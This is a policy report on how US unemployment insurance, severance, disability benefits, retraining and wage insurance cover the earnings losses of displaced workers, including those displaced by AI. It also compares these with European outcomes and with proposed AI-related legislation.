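Public cash benefits and food assistance replaced about a third of the income that displaced US workers lost over two years. Nearly all of that support came from unemployment insurance. It normally ends within six months, while the earnings loss can last for decades. Longer benefits protect families and add fairly little to the time workers spend out of work, but they don't help someone who has already taken a lower-paying job.

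### How unemployment insurance works

Employers fund US unemployment insurance through payroll taxes. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026), the federal government sets broad rules, and each state runs its own program and sets its own benefit amounts.

To qualify for unemployment benefits, people must have lost their job through no fault of their own, have enough recent earnings, and be able to work and actively looking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) states that the system generally excludes the self-employed and people with no recent earnings. Graduates looking for a first job therefore get no benefits. States also usually reject people who quit without good cause, were fired for misconduct or turned down suitable work.

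The earnings test can also exclude people who work all year. The New Jersey Division of Unemployment Insurance's *How we calculate benefits* lists two ways to meet the 2026 minimum: earning at least $310 a week for at least 20 weeks, or earning at least $15,500 in total. Someone who earned $290 a week for 52 weeks would have made $15,080 and met neither requirement.

For most people with steady jobs in New York, the weekly unemployment benefit is their pay in their best recent quarter divided by 26, or about half their weekly pay, under the law published by the New York State Senate. The state caps this benefit, and Gusmano, Piccigallo and Ng report in *New York State Drastically Increases Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance* that the cap rose from $504 to $869 a week in October 2025. The table applies that cap to two workers with steady pay.

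| | Middle earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Pay in best quarter | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| Best quarter ÷ 26 | $481 | $1,442 |
| Weekly benefit after the cap | $481 | $869 |
| Share of weekly pay replaced | 50% | 30% |
| Most the worker can receive, over 26 weeks | $12,500 | $22,594 |
| That maximum as a share of a year's pay | 25% | 15% |

The cap affects anyone who earned more than about $90,000 a year. Under the old cap, the high earner would have received less than 18% of their pay. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as those in software and law, pay well enough for the cap to matter.

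Kentucky pays a weekly benefit of 1.1923% of the past year's wages, up to $720, according to the Kentucky Career Center's *Unemployment Insurance Benefits Calculator*. The middle earner would get $596 a week there, more than in New York, but the high earner would get only the $720 maximum.

Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but 16 states pay for fewer, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* The shortest maximum is 12 weeks, which at $481 a week comes to less than $5,800.

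In a recession, people can claim unemployment benefits for longer. The permanent Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Congress has also created temporary extra benefits nine times since 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the 2007–09 recession, some people could claim for up to 99 weeks.

Gradual automation might never trigger these extensions. Extended Benefits depend on unemployment across a whole state, so workers in an occupation could lose jobs for years without qualifying for extra weeks. The programme is not currently active in any state. Someone who loses a job to AI while national unemployment is about 4% can get benefits only for the ordinary maximum number of weeks, even if nobody is hiring in their occupation.

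### What US job losers actually received

East and Simon (2024), in *The safety net and job loss*, measured how much displaced workers received from all the main US benefit programs between 1996 and 2013. Their data came from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which follows the same households for three to four years and records their monthly earnings and benefits. The workers in their sample were aged 24 to 55 and had held the lost job for at least a year.

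Cash and near-cash programmes, including food assistance, replaced an average of 32% of lost income over the two years after the job loss. They also cut the chance of falling into poverty by 18 percentage points. Unemployment insurance paid 97% of the money.

*How Well Insured are Job Losers?* (East and Simon, 2020 working paper, revised 2022) reports that the average worker earned $4,485 a month, in 2015 dollars, before losing their job. Earnings fell by 50 to 68% in the first six months, and were still 39% lower after one year and 34% lower after two. In the months just after the loss, unemployment insurance paid an average of $562 a month across all job losers, including those who received nothing. Food stamps, the next largest source, paid an extra $13.

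Food stamps paid so little extra partly because many poor families already received them. A family's payment can rise when its income falls, but not nearly enough to replace a wage. Cash welfare, school meals and help with energy bills added even less.

In the working paper, the poorest families also had the smallest share of their lost earnings replaced. Workers whose households had been below the poverty line got back 20%, compared with 27 to 29% for those with incomes between one and five times the poverty line. The share was lower at higher incomes because benefits are capped.

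The poorest workers were less well covered mainly because fewer of them qualified for unemployment insurance. They were more likely to lack the required earnings or work history, or to be self-employed. Judged on earnings and self-employment together, they were 9.4 percentage points less likely to qualify than workers just above the poverty line.

The published version is more favourable. It describes the safety net as generally progressive, doing more for people with lower incomes, though with important gaps for some disadvantaged groups. It is therefore uncertain whether the poorest workers do worse on average, but those who fail the earnings test can lose their whole wage and get almost nothing to replace it.

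The 32% is also uncertain because people under-report benefits in surveys. When East and Simon corrected for this in the working paper, the average replacement rate rose from 25% to about 40%. Even 40% is well below the rate in Denmark, where transfers replaced two-thirds of households' lost wages over two years.

Cash benefits don't replace health insurance that came with a job, either. Public health insurance made up for only 17% of the loss in private coverage, and more people were uninsured two years after losing their jobs than before. Most of the study period came before the Affordable Care Act expanded coverage, so the gap is probably smaller now.

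### Benefits last months and losses last years

Two years after the job loss, benefits still replaced 28% of lost income. East and Simon attribute this largely to the unusually long benefit extensions after the 2007–09 recession. In a normal year, most people's benefits would have run out long before then.

Rothstein and Valletta (2017), in *Scraping By*, used the same survey to follow people in the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions who were still out of work when their extended benefits ran out. Over the next six months, food stamps and other programmes replaced only a little of the lost income, and many more families fell into poverty. The pattern was similar for families who had been poor before the job loss and those who had been comfortable. This helps to explain why household spending drops sharply when benefits end.

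But even benefits that never ran out would leave much of the loss uncovered, because they stop when someone finds work. In the earlier example, a man who earned $50,000 lost his job in a recession and earned $19,500 less in the first year. If all of that loss came from about 20 weeks without work, New York's unemployment insurance would replace half of it, or $9,750. If he then takes a job that pays $40,000, he earns $10,000 a year less than he used to and receives no further benefits.

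His total loss over twenty years is $184,500, so the benefits replace about 5% of it, or about 8% in present value. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover lower hourly pay, which caused most of the long-run loss in Washington State. Wage insurance does, but only for a limited time.

The 32% from East and Simon describes the first two years, when people are most likely to be out of work and entitled to benefits, so it shouldn't be applied to a lifetime loss.

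### Would longer benefits help?

Longer benefits give families more time before they have to sell assets, skip medical care or take the first job available. They may also protect health. *Quantifying the Benefits of Social Insurance* (Kuka 2018) compared US states as they changed their rules and found that more generous benefits raised health insurance coverage and health care use. When unemployment was high, people in more generous states also reported better health.

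The usual objection to extending benefits, that people search less hard for work, is correct, but most estimates of the effect are small. Rothstein's *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011) estimated that the US extensions raised the unemployment rate in early 2011 by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have stopped looking for work.

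Farber and Valletta (2015), in *Do Extended Unemployment Benefits Lengthen Unemployment Spells?*, also found that benefit extensions during the recessions of the early and late 2000s made people's unemployment slightly longer, mainly because fewer of them left the labour force rather than because fewer found jobs. Claimants have to look for work to keep their benefits, so it makes sense that some stop looking when the payments end.

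This matters for gradual automation because much of the harm in Levy Yeyati's model comes from people who leave the labour force for good. But someone who searches for another six months and then retires has received more income without returning to work. The US studies are better evidence that longer benefits delay people leaving the labour force than that they prevent it.

Longer benefits also seem to be better value in a recession. In *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (2012), Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender used German rules that gave longer benefits to workers above certain ages. An extra month of benefits didn't lengthen joblessness any more in recessions than in good times, but many more people ran out of benefits in recessions. More of the extra money therefore went to people who would have been out of work anyway.

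For workers displaced by AI, the number of vacancies they can realistically fill matters more than the national unemployment rate. Workers in a disappearing occupation face something like a recession even when the rest of the economy is growing. That is a reason to give them longer benefits, and to combine those benefits with help in changing occupation, because vacancies in their old one won't come back.

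### Severance pay

Severance pay comes from the employer, usually as a lump sum or a few months of continued pay. In the United States, only about 20% of job losers get any, and those who do tend to have had higher incomes. In East and Simon's data, severance income rose by an average of $600 just after the job loss and fell to zero within four months.

Unlike unemployment benefits, a lump sum is not lost when the worker finds a new job, so it can cover part of a permanent pay cut. But it still makes some people search for longer, because they can afford to. In Austria, workers with at least three years' tenure were entitled to severance of two months' pay. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007), in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, compared workers just above and just below that limit and found that severance reduced the job-finding rate by 8 to 12%, and that the extra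 search time did not lead to better jobs.

Severance suits permanent job loss better than temporary layoffs, because a firm that expects to rehire its workers has little reason to pay it. It also makes employers bear some of the cost of automating jobs. Two months' severance would give someone earning $50,000 a year about $8,300, but most US workers in that position get nothing, and freelancers have no employer to pay it.

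### Disability benefits and early retirement

Disability benefits last much longer than unemployment insurance, so some displaced workers have relied on them when other support ran out. One year after a job loss, the number of people receiving Social Security payments was 86% higher than before, and the number receiving Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly, was 78% higher. Few people in the sample were old enough for a pension, so most of the new claims were probably for disability. Both numbers were very low to begin with, and neither programme replaced much of the average worker's lost income. For workers hurt by Chinese competition, disability benefits replaced about 5% of lost earnings.

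US disability insurance requires a condition that prevents substantial work and is expected to last at least a year. Losing a job can leave someone who already has a bad back or heart disease unable to find an employer who will accommodate it. Rothstein and Valletta found that more people described themselves as disabled after their unemployment benefits ended.

The main drawback of disability benefits is that they reduce work. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) estimates this effect using the fact that some US examiners approve more claims than others. For about 23% of applicants, the decision depended on the examiner. Employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefits. The difference was 50 points for people with the least severe conditions and zero for those with the most severe.

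Disability benefits are a poor response to a temporary fall in demand, because few people return to work once they start claiming. They can be the right support for a sick worker whose occupation has disappeared. As general support for people displaced by AI, they would force healthy workers either to go without or to prove they can't work.

Early retirement has similar costs. Americans can claim a Social Security pension from age 62, but those whose full retirement age is 67 get 30% less for life if they claim at 62. Someone entitled to $2,000 a month at 67 would receive $1,400. Claiming early may still be reasonable for a 63-year-old with little chance of finding another job, but a 50-year-old is too young to claim.

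When its steel industry declined in the late 1980s, Austria extended unemployment benefits from 30 weeks to 209 weeks for workers aged 50 or over in the worst-hit regions. Lalive (2008), in *How do extended benefits affect unemployment duration?*, compared workers on either side of the age limit and the regional borders. Each extra week of benefits lengthened unemployment by at least 0.09 weeks for men and 0.32 weeks for women. Over the full 179 extra weeks, that implies about 16 more weeks of unemployment for men and 57 for women.

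Lalive's explanation is that many women, who could retire earlier than men at the time, lived on the benefits until they could draw a pension. Long benefits can turn into early retirement for anyone close enough to pension age. That protects older families from a permanent fall in demand for their work and frees vacancies and training places for others, but the public pays for years of benefits and loses the work these people would have done. It would be hard to justify after a short recession, when many of them could have gone back to their old jobs.

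### Short-time work

Short-time work schemes pay part of the wages that staff lose when their employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying some people off. In US states that run such schemes, a worker whose hours fall by 20% typically gets 20% of their weekly unemployment benefit.

Suppose five New Yorkers each earn $50,000 a year, or about $962 a week, and their employer has a fifth less work. If the employer lays off one of them, that worker loses $962 a week and gets $481 in benefits. If all five work a fifth fewer hours, each loses $192 a week and gets $96 in benefits. The total shortfall is $481 a week either way, but cutting hours means five families each lose 10% of their income instead of one family losing half. All five workers also keep their seniority and a job that may suit them unusually well, so they avoid the main causes of lasting earnings losses.

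European evidence suggests that short-time work schemes save jobs when demand falls sharply but temporarily. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that Italy's scheme cut hours and saved many jobs during the downturn after 2008. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) found that France's scheme saved jobs at firms whose sales had collapsed. Other firms took the subsidy for jobs that were never in danger, which is the main waste in these schemes.

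Short-time work subsidies are much less useful when the fall in demand lasts. Giupponi and Landais found that weak firms were the most likely to use the subsidy, and that it reduced hiring at stronger firms by keeping workers at the weak ones. If AI permanently does a fifth of a team's work, the subsidy only delays the job cuts.

Delaying layoffs could still help if enough people leave in the meantime. If workers leave at the 4.7% a year that Lehr and Restrepo estimate for US routine jobs, a team would take about four and a half years to shrink by a fifth without layoffs. A short-time work scheme designed for recessions would normally end long before that. Short-time work might therefore suit an employer that needs a few months to retrain workers for other tasks, but not one that no longer needs those workers.

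### Current proposals for reform

Several members of Congress want to change unemployment insurance because of AI. The most detailed proposal is a draft bill that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released in October 2026. The draft, the Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and pay at least 75% of previous wages, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have to comply by January 2028.

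According to IBTimes UK, New York's current cap reflects a legal target of half the state's average wage, which implies an average wage of about $1,740 a week. Under the bill, the cap would have to be at least about $1,160. The middle earner's weekly benefit would rise from $481 to $721, and the high earner's from $869 to about $1,160, or 40% of pay.

These increases would help most in the first six months, but they would also weaken the incentive to accept a worse job. If the middle earner's best offer paid 20% less than their old job, it would pay $769 a week, only $48 more than the benefit before tax. Higher benefits might give people time to find something better, although the longer searches in Austria didn't lead to better jobs.

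The bill also includes a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others who don't qualify for ordinary benefits. The United States did something similar in 2020, and Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88%. The share varied by state, from 90% in California to 25% in Florida, where benefits ran out sooner. Equitable Growth, a think tank that supports a broader safety net, argues that an allowance should also cover people looking for their first job. That would be the only measure discussed here to help graduates who can't find work because firms stop hiring.

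Extending unemployment benefits during downturns would help gradually displaced workers less, because unemployment might not rise enough to trigger the extension. A new bill would let people claim for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, more than twice the current national rate (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain, is the part of the bill that best fits a permanent loss of demand. Blake says the support would last up to 26 extra weeks, but also cites a report that it could last up to two years. It would not depend on a recession, but administrators would have to decide who lost a job because of AI, and employers' explanations are unreliable. A customer-service agent might qualify if the employer blamed a chatbot but be refused if it blamed weak sales.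 Basing eligibility on long tenure or a shrinking occupation would avoid that problem but cost more.

Wyden would pay for the support with a tax on data centres. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would also make the technology industry pay, through a fund for training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted by his office in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

Both bills' prospects have improved. Democrats won control of the House and Senate in November, as Harris (2026) notes in *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families*. But sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump could veto them. For now, a household forecast should use existing state rules.

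## Which programmes helped displaced workers earn again?

The best US evidence is for wage insurance. Workers just old enough to qualify for it returned to work sooner than slightly younger ones and earned more over the next four years. One careful study found that retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) raised earnings for several years, but the official evaluation found that participants lost income overall. In Europe, displaced workers recover much better in Denmark and Sweden than in Italy, Spain and Portugal, but nobody has established how much of the difference is due to help with training and job search.

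### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid for retraining and for up to three years of unemployment benefits while people trained. It also offered counselling and money for job searches and moving. Workers qualified only if the Department of Labor agreed that they had lost their jobs because of trade.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) describes how workers qualified. Workers or their representatives filed a petition about a particular plant. An investigator then checked whether imports had reduced the firm's sales, whether the firm had moved production abroad, or whether it supplied or bought from a firm that met either condition. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone the plant laid off between certain dates could claim. Investigators could subpoena company records, but separating the effects of trade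 from those of automation still took considerable judgement. They approved about 61% of petitions over the programme's life.

Congress let TAA's authorisation lapse, so nobody who lost a job after June 30, 2022 can receive benefits (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The programme now serves only workers approved earlier, and the Trump administration has proposed ending that too.

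Even when Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was open, it reached few people. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, reviews its history in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Officials rejected all 26 applications they received in the first six years. They approved 81% in 1980, but less than 15% in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

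TAA was a small programme because few people got in, but it spent a substantial amount on those who did. Between 2009 and 2022, it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 displaced workers, or about $27,000 each.

### Did TAA's retraining raise earnings?

Comparing displaced workers who retrained with those who didn't can easily mislead. Those who enrol may be more motivated, or they may have worse job prospects and so less to lose by spending two years in a classroom.

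Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using differences between investigators. Some approved far more petitions than others, and which investigator a petition went to was close to random. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect of approval = difference in average earnings ÷ difference in approval rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones approve 60%. If workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators earn $10,000 more on average over ten years than those whose petitions went to strict ones, the extra 20 percentage points of approvals must account for the difference. That implies a gain of $10,000 ÷ 0.20, or $50,000, for each worker whose approval depended on the investigator.

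The real estimate, based on about 300,000 displaced workers, was also about $50,000 over ten years. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained but more than made up for it later. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. In counties with high unemployment, approval made people about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. That is a large response, given how few factory workers left the places hit hardest by Chinese imports.

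By the tenth year, however, approved workers were earning no more per year than the others. The gains faded only in states where training courses were short. Hyman suggests that these courses taught skills that were in demand at the time but soon became outdated. If AI keeps changing what employers want, short courses could lose their value even faster.

Hyman puts the cost of supporting a participant at about $10,000 a year for two years of training, plus $15,000 a year in unemployment benefits. Counting these costs and the income lost during training, he estimates a modest return to the public of between 0% and 9.1% a year. He regards this as a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the programme. Families get a higher return because they receive the benefits and don't pay for the training.

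The official evaluation of TAA, by D'Amico and Schochet (2012), was much less favourable. Equitable Growth reports that after four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers in employment and earnings, but had not made up the income they lost while training, even counting their TAA payments. The evaluators estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

The timing of the recession explains some of the disagreement. The workers in the official evaluation lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Those who looked for work straight away had a year or two before the recession began, while those who trained for two or three years finished in the middle of it.

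The evaluation also stopped after four years, whereas Hyman followed workers for ten, but a longer follow-up alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap between their results. In year four, participants earned only about as much as the comparison group. To reach a $50,000 gain by year ten, they would have needed to earn over $8,300 a year more than that group for the next six years, and even more to make up for their earlier losses.

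The comparison groups may therefore matter most. D'Amico and Schochet matched people who used TAA with people who had similar recorded characteristics but claimed only unemployment benefits. If the people who chose long retraining already had poorer prospects, the programme would appear to do harm. Hyman's method covers everyone named in a petition, so it doesn't depend on who chose to enrol.

That makes Hyman's estimate the more convincing of the two, but it applies only to workers whose petitions some investigators would have approved and others denied. Any investigator would have approved a petition from a plant that had obviously closed because of imports, so the study can't measure how much those workers gained. Approval brought money as well as training. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to training, partly because he found no sign that people used the money to put off looking for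 work.

### Could training help people leave AI-exposed jobs?

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of federally funded training in the United States from 2012 to 2023 to compare trainees' earnings with those of similar people who received only help with job search. Workers from highly AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25% less than workers from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained 29% less than those who took more general training.

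This comparison group is better than one of people who never sought help, because its members had approached the same public system as the trainees. The comparison can show roughly what training adds to job-search assistance, but not what the two achieve together compared with no help. The people who trained may also have been more determined, or caseworkers may have chosen them because they seemed likely to finish.

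Most of these people trained before employers began to use chatbots widely. The results therefore show that workers in the kinds of jobs AI can affect are able to learn new ones, but not which of today's courses will lead to jobs that still exist in ten years.

Course design seems to matter a great deal. Dynan and colleagues call the overall US record on training mixed, but cite a 2022 review by Katz and colleagues that found substantial, lasting gains from programmes aimed at particular industries. These programmes choose fields where local employers need staff, teach both job-specific and general workplace skills, and support people while they train. They also screen applicants, so the average displaced worker might gain less than the people studied.

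The number of vacancies limits how many workers any of these courses can help. A programme that trains 200 medical technicians in a city with 200 openings can do very well one year, then do badly the next with the same teaching because those openings have been filled. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States also spends less than a fifth as much public money on training and employment services as the average advanced economy.

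### How wage insurance works

A 30-year-old has decades in which to recover the cost of retraining, but a 58-year-old doesn't. From 2009, TAA therefore offered workers aged 50 and over an alternative that didn't require training. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government covered up to half of the difference for up to two years:

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

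The total could not exceed $10,000, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing. The limits were slightly higher from 2009 to 2011. The examples below use the standard limits and assume that the worker qualifies for the full two years.

| Old pay | New pay | Half the yearly gap | Total payment over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $45,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
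| $60,000 | $35,000 | $12,500 | $10,000, because of the cap |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0, because the new pay is over $50,000 |

The third worker loses $50,000 over the two years and gets back only a fifth of it. The fourth, who could be a software developer or paralegal manager displaced by AI, would get no help despite a 40% pay cut. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would need higher limits to cover professional jobs.

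The two-year payment period began when a worker found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Someone whose benefits ran out after six months and who found work a year after that would have only one year of payments left.

Even the full wage insurance payment is small compared with a lasting loss of earnings. The man in the earlier example, whose earnings fell from $50,000 to about $40,000, loses $109,500 in the first ten years. Wage insurance would cover about 9% of that, and adding his unemployment benefits would bring the total to roughly 18%.

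The larger benefit could come from getting people back to work sooner. While the insurance lasts, someone who used to earn $50,000 and takes a $40,000 job receives $45,000 a year in total, which gives them more reason to look for work and accept an offer. But people may accept poor jobs too quickly and be stuck with low pay when the payments stop.

Families can't buy this insurance privately. Hyman and colleagues suggest that workers who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to sign up, which would make it too expensive for everyone else.

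### What happened at age 50

Wage insurance started at age 50, so Hyman and colleagues could compare workers who lost their jobs just before and just after that age, two groups that should otherwise have been almost identical. The study covers 76,500 displaced workers at about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for TAA. The Department of Labor had approved the petitions covering 28,000 of these workers and rejected those covering the other 48,500.

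Two years after the job loss, employment among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. However, US disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. This appears in the results for rejected workers, who couldn't get wage insurance at any age. Their employment was 7.7 points lower just above the limit. Taking the difference between the two groups removes the effect of the disability rules:

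effect of wage insurance = 8.8 − (−7.7) = 16.5 percentage points

By this method, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The calculation is valid only if the disability rules affect both groups equally. Some evidence supports this assumption. The rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance does not change, and the two groups responded similarly. Readers who doubt the adjustment can treat the 8.8 points as a cautious estimate.

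In the four years after losing their jobs, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in total than workers just too young to qualify, not counting the insurance payments. The younger group earned $68,630 on average, so the gain was about 26%. Almost all of it came from spending nearly four fewer months out of work.

The effect of wage insurance on employment faded to zero after four years. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, and they didn't end up in noticeably better or worse jobs. Wage insurance therefore doesn't seem to trap many people in bad jobs or move many into growing industries. Only about 60% of all displaced workers aged 47 to 53 had jobs after four years, so most of the damage from displacement remained.

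Many eligible workers had never heard of the programme, so Hyman and colleagues limited their main analysis to firms where they predicted relatively high use. The effects were smaller where predicted use was lower. A new programme would need good publicity to get similar results.

They also found that the programme paid for itself, because the extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments. This is plausible because the average recipient claimed only about $5,600. To break even, the government would have needed to recover 31% of the extra $18,000 in earnings if every eligible worker had claimed that amount, or about 16% if half had. The estimate leaves out any savings on disability benefits, which would make the result more favourable.

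### Would it work for younger workers, or for many at once?

The study gets its strength from the age limit, but the limit also means that it measures the effect only on people who lost jobs at around 50. The effects were similar for men and women, across races and education levels, and in places with high and low unemployment, but we can't infer from these comparisons what the effect would be on people who lost jobs at 30.

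Younger workers could gain less. Most find jobs sooner anyway, so more of the money would go to people who didn't need the encouragement. They also have more years to benefit from waiting for a better match or learning a new occupation, so a hasty choice could hurt them more.

Long unemployment can reduce the pay that employers offer, and a younger worker would live with that reduction for longer. Hyman and colleagues calculate that wage insurance should be most useful where this happens.

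An earlier Canadian trial wasn't limited to older workers. It offered randomly selected displaced workers in five cities 75% of the pay gap for two years, a more generous subsidy than the US scheme's. The effects were modest, but the trial was small and many people couldn't find a full-time job within the required 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who returned to work took longer than that, so a similar deadline would have excluded many of them. The Canadian result is a reason to avoid short deadlines, but it is weak evidence about whether age matters.

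A bigger problem is scale, because fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for US wage insurance. Such a small group can take jobs more quickly without making it much harder for anyone else to find one. If hundreds of thousands of customer-service agents had the insurance at the same time, many would compete for the same vacancies.

If half of the extra earnings came at the expense of other job seekers, the net gain would fall from $18,000 to $9,000 per eligible worker. Assuming half of the eligible workers claimed the average payment, the government would have to recover 31% of the net gain to break even, instead of 16%. The programme might still be worth having, but it would be much less likely to pay for itself.

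Employers might also respond to a large scheme by offering lower wages. They had little reason to do so under TAA, because they didn't know which applicants were eligible. If nearly every displaced worker were eligible, an employer could guess that the government would cover half of any pay cut.

Wage insurance suits displaced workers who could get a job fairly soon but only at lower pay. Even a universal scheme would give nothing to graduates looking for a first job or to workers whose pay stagnates.

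### Why do displaced workers recover better in Denmark and Sweden?

Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, used the same method to measure losses after mass layoffs in seven European countries. They followed workers aged 50 or under who had at least three years' tenure and worked at sites with at least 50 employees. They compared each displaced worker with a similar one who hadn't lost a job in a mass layoff that year.

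Using the same method for every country is important because details of the method can change the estimated loss. Earlier estimates for France alone ranged from 16% to 36%. Comparing displaced workers only with people who stay with the same employer can double the estimate, so these results aren't directly comparable with the US ones.

| Country | Earnings after one year | Earnings after five years | Chance of having any work in year five (percentage points) | Daily pay of those in work, year five |
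|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 | −17% |

Portuguese workers who found new jobs took about the same small cut in daily pay as Danish workers who did. But far fewer displaced workers found jobs in Portugal, so their average earnings fell by about twice as much. By a rough calculation that assumes everyone without work lost an average worker's pay, differences in employment explain all of the gap in earnings losses between Portugal and Denmark, about 85% of the gap between Italy and Denmark, and less than 60% of the gap between Spain and Denmark. The share is lower for Spain because Spanish workers who found new jobs also took much larger pay cuts.

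In Italy, Spain and Portugal, between 15% and 25% of workers displaced in 2010 still hadn't returned to work five years later. Women were more likely than men to leave work permanently, especially in southern Europe. Some of these people may have been self-employed or in public jobs that the records don't cover, but Bertheau and colleagues judge that this can't explain most of the difference.

Active labour-market policy, meaning public spending on training, job-search help and placement, may explain why displaced workers' earnings losses differ between countries. *Earnings declines following job loss in mass layoffs differ between countries* (2022), a summary from VATT, a Finnish research institute involved in the study, reports that losses three years after displacement were smaller in countries that made more use of such policy, and smaller within a country at times when it made more use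 of it. Employment protection, union coverage and total spending on labour-market policies were not reliably linked to earnings losses.

This makes it less likely that Denmark and Sweden do better simply because they spend more on the unemployed in general. But VATT's *Long-term effects of losing a job are less severe in northern Europe* describes the results as only correlational. With seven countries, it is hard to separate the effect of active policy from other differences between them. France's losses were also close to the Nordic ones, so a country doesn't seem to need the full Nordic system to get similar results.

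Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily. During the period studied, the authorities expected people on Denmark's long-lasting unemployment benefits to meet advisers regularly, and could require them to join training or take a subsidised job. These requirements are meant to keep people from gradually leaving the workforce.

In Sweden, unions and employers jointly run job security councils, which employers pay for under collective agreements. The councils' advisers can help workers with job searches, career choices and training as soon as the workers receive notice, before they are unemployed. This support would suit gradual automation well if employers announced cuts early. It would do less for people who lose work without a formal layoff, such as freelancers.

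A version for the United States would need new institutions, because far fewer American workers are covered by collective agreements. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining nationwide. That would bring help closer to the workplace, but the plan aims to strengthen unions as well as place workers in jobs, so opponents of stronger unions are unlikely to support it.

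Finding displaced workers a job quickly isn't enough to restore their pay. In all seven countries, they tended to move to lower-paying employers, which accounted for anywhere from 35% of the daily pay loss in Spain to all of it in Portugal. If governments judge placement services only by how fast people find jobs, advisers have little reason to look for employers that pay well.

### Should aid depend on why someone lost the job?

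Trade Adjustment Assistance was open only to people who had lost their jobs because of trade. Some proposals would set a similar condition for AI. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an automation adjustment assistance programme that could expand if job losses grew. The Senate Democrats' draft bill would pay Transition Wages only to workers displaced by AI.

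There is a reasonable case for limiting a programme to workers displaced by technology. They seem to lose somewhat more than other displaced workers, and a narrower programme can give each of them more. It may also reduce opposition to technological change. Equitable Growth describes research by Yotam Margalit on the 2004 US election, which found that the governing party lost more votes over jobs lost to foreign competition than over other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had rejected more applicants for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

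However, TAA's history suggests that officials can't reliably identify the cause of a job loss. Rejected petitions often looked much like approved ones, and the outcome depended a good deal on which investigator handled the case. This allowed Hyman to measure the programme's effects, but it also means that similar workers got or lost tens of thousands of dollars' worth of help by luck.

AI would be harder to identify than imports as the cause of a job loss. Customs records show what a country buys from abroad, but no equivalent record shows which tasks AI has taken over. Even a fairly accurate test would make many mistakes. Suppose AI causes 200 out of every 1,000 job losses, and officials approve 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. They would approve 160 people displaced by AI and 80 who weren't, so a third of the people in the programme wouldn't qualify. They would also turn away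 40 people displaced by AI, a fifth of those the programme was designed for.

Checking the cause of a layoff also takes time. Some workers waited months or years after losing a job to get help from TAA, though help might have done the most good early on. Equitable Growth suggests approving whole occupations or industries in advance, and helping people before they are laid off.

In the 1960s, some employers and unions set up automation funds to help workers whom machines were replacing. The managers of the fund at Armour & Company, a meatpacking firm, learned from early failures and combined retraining with help to move. These funds reduced the harm to workers but did not prevent it entirely.

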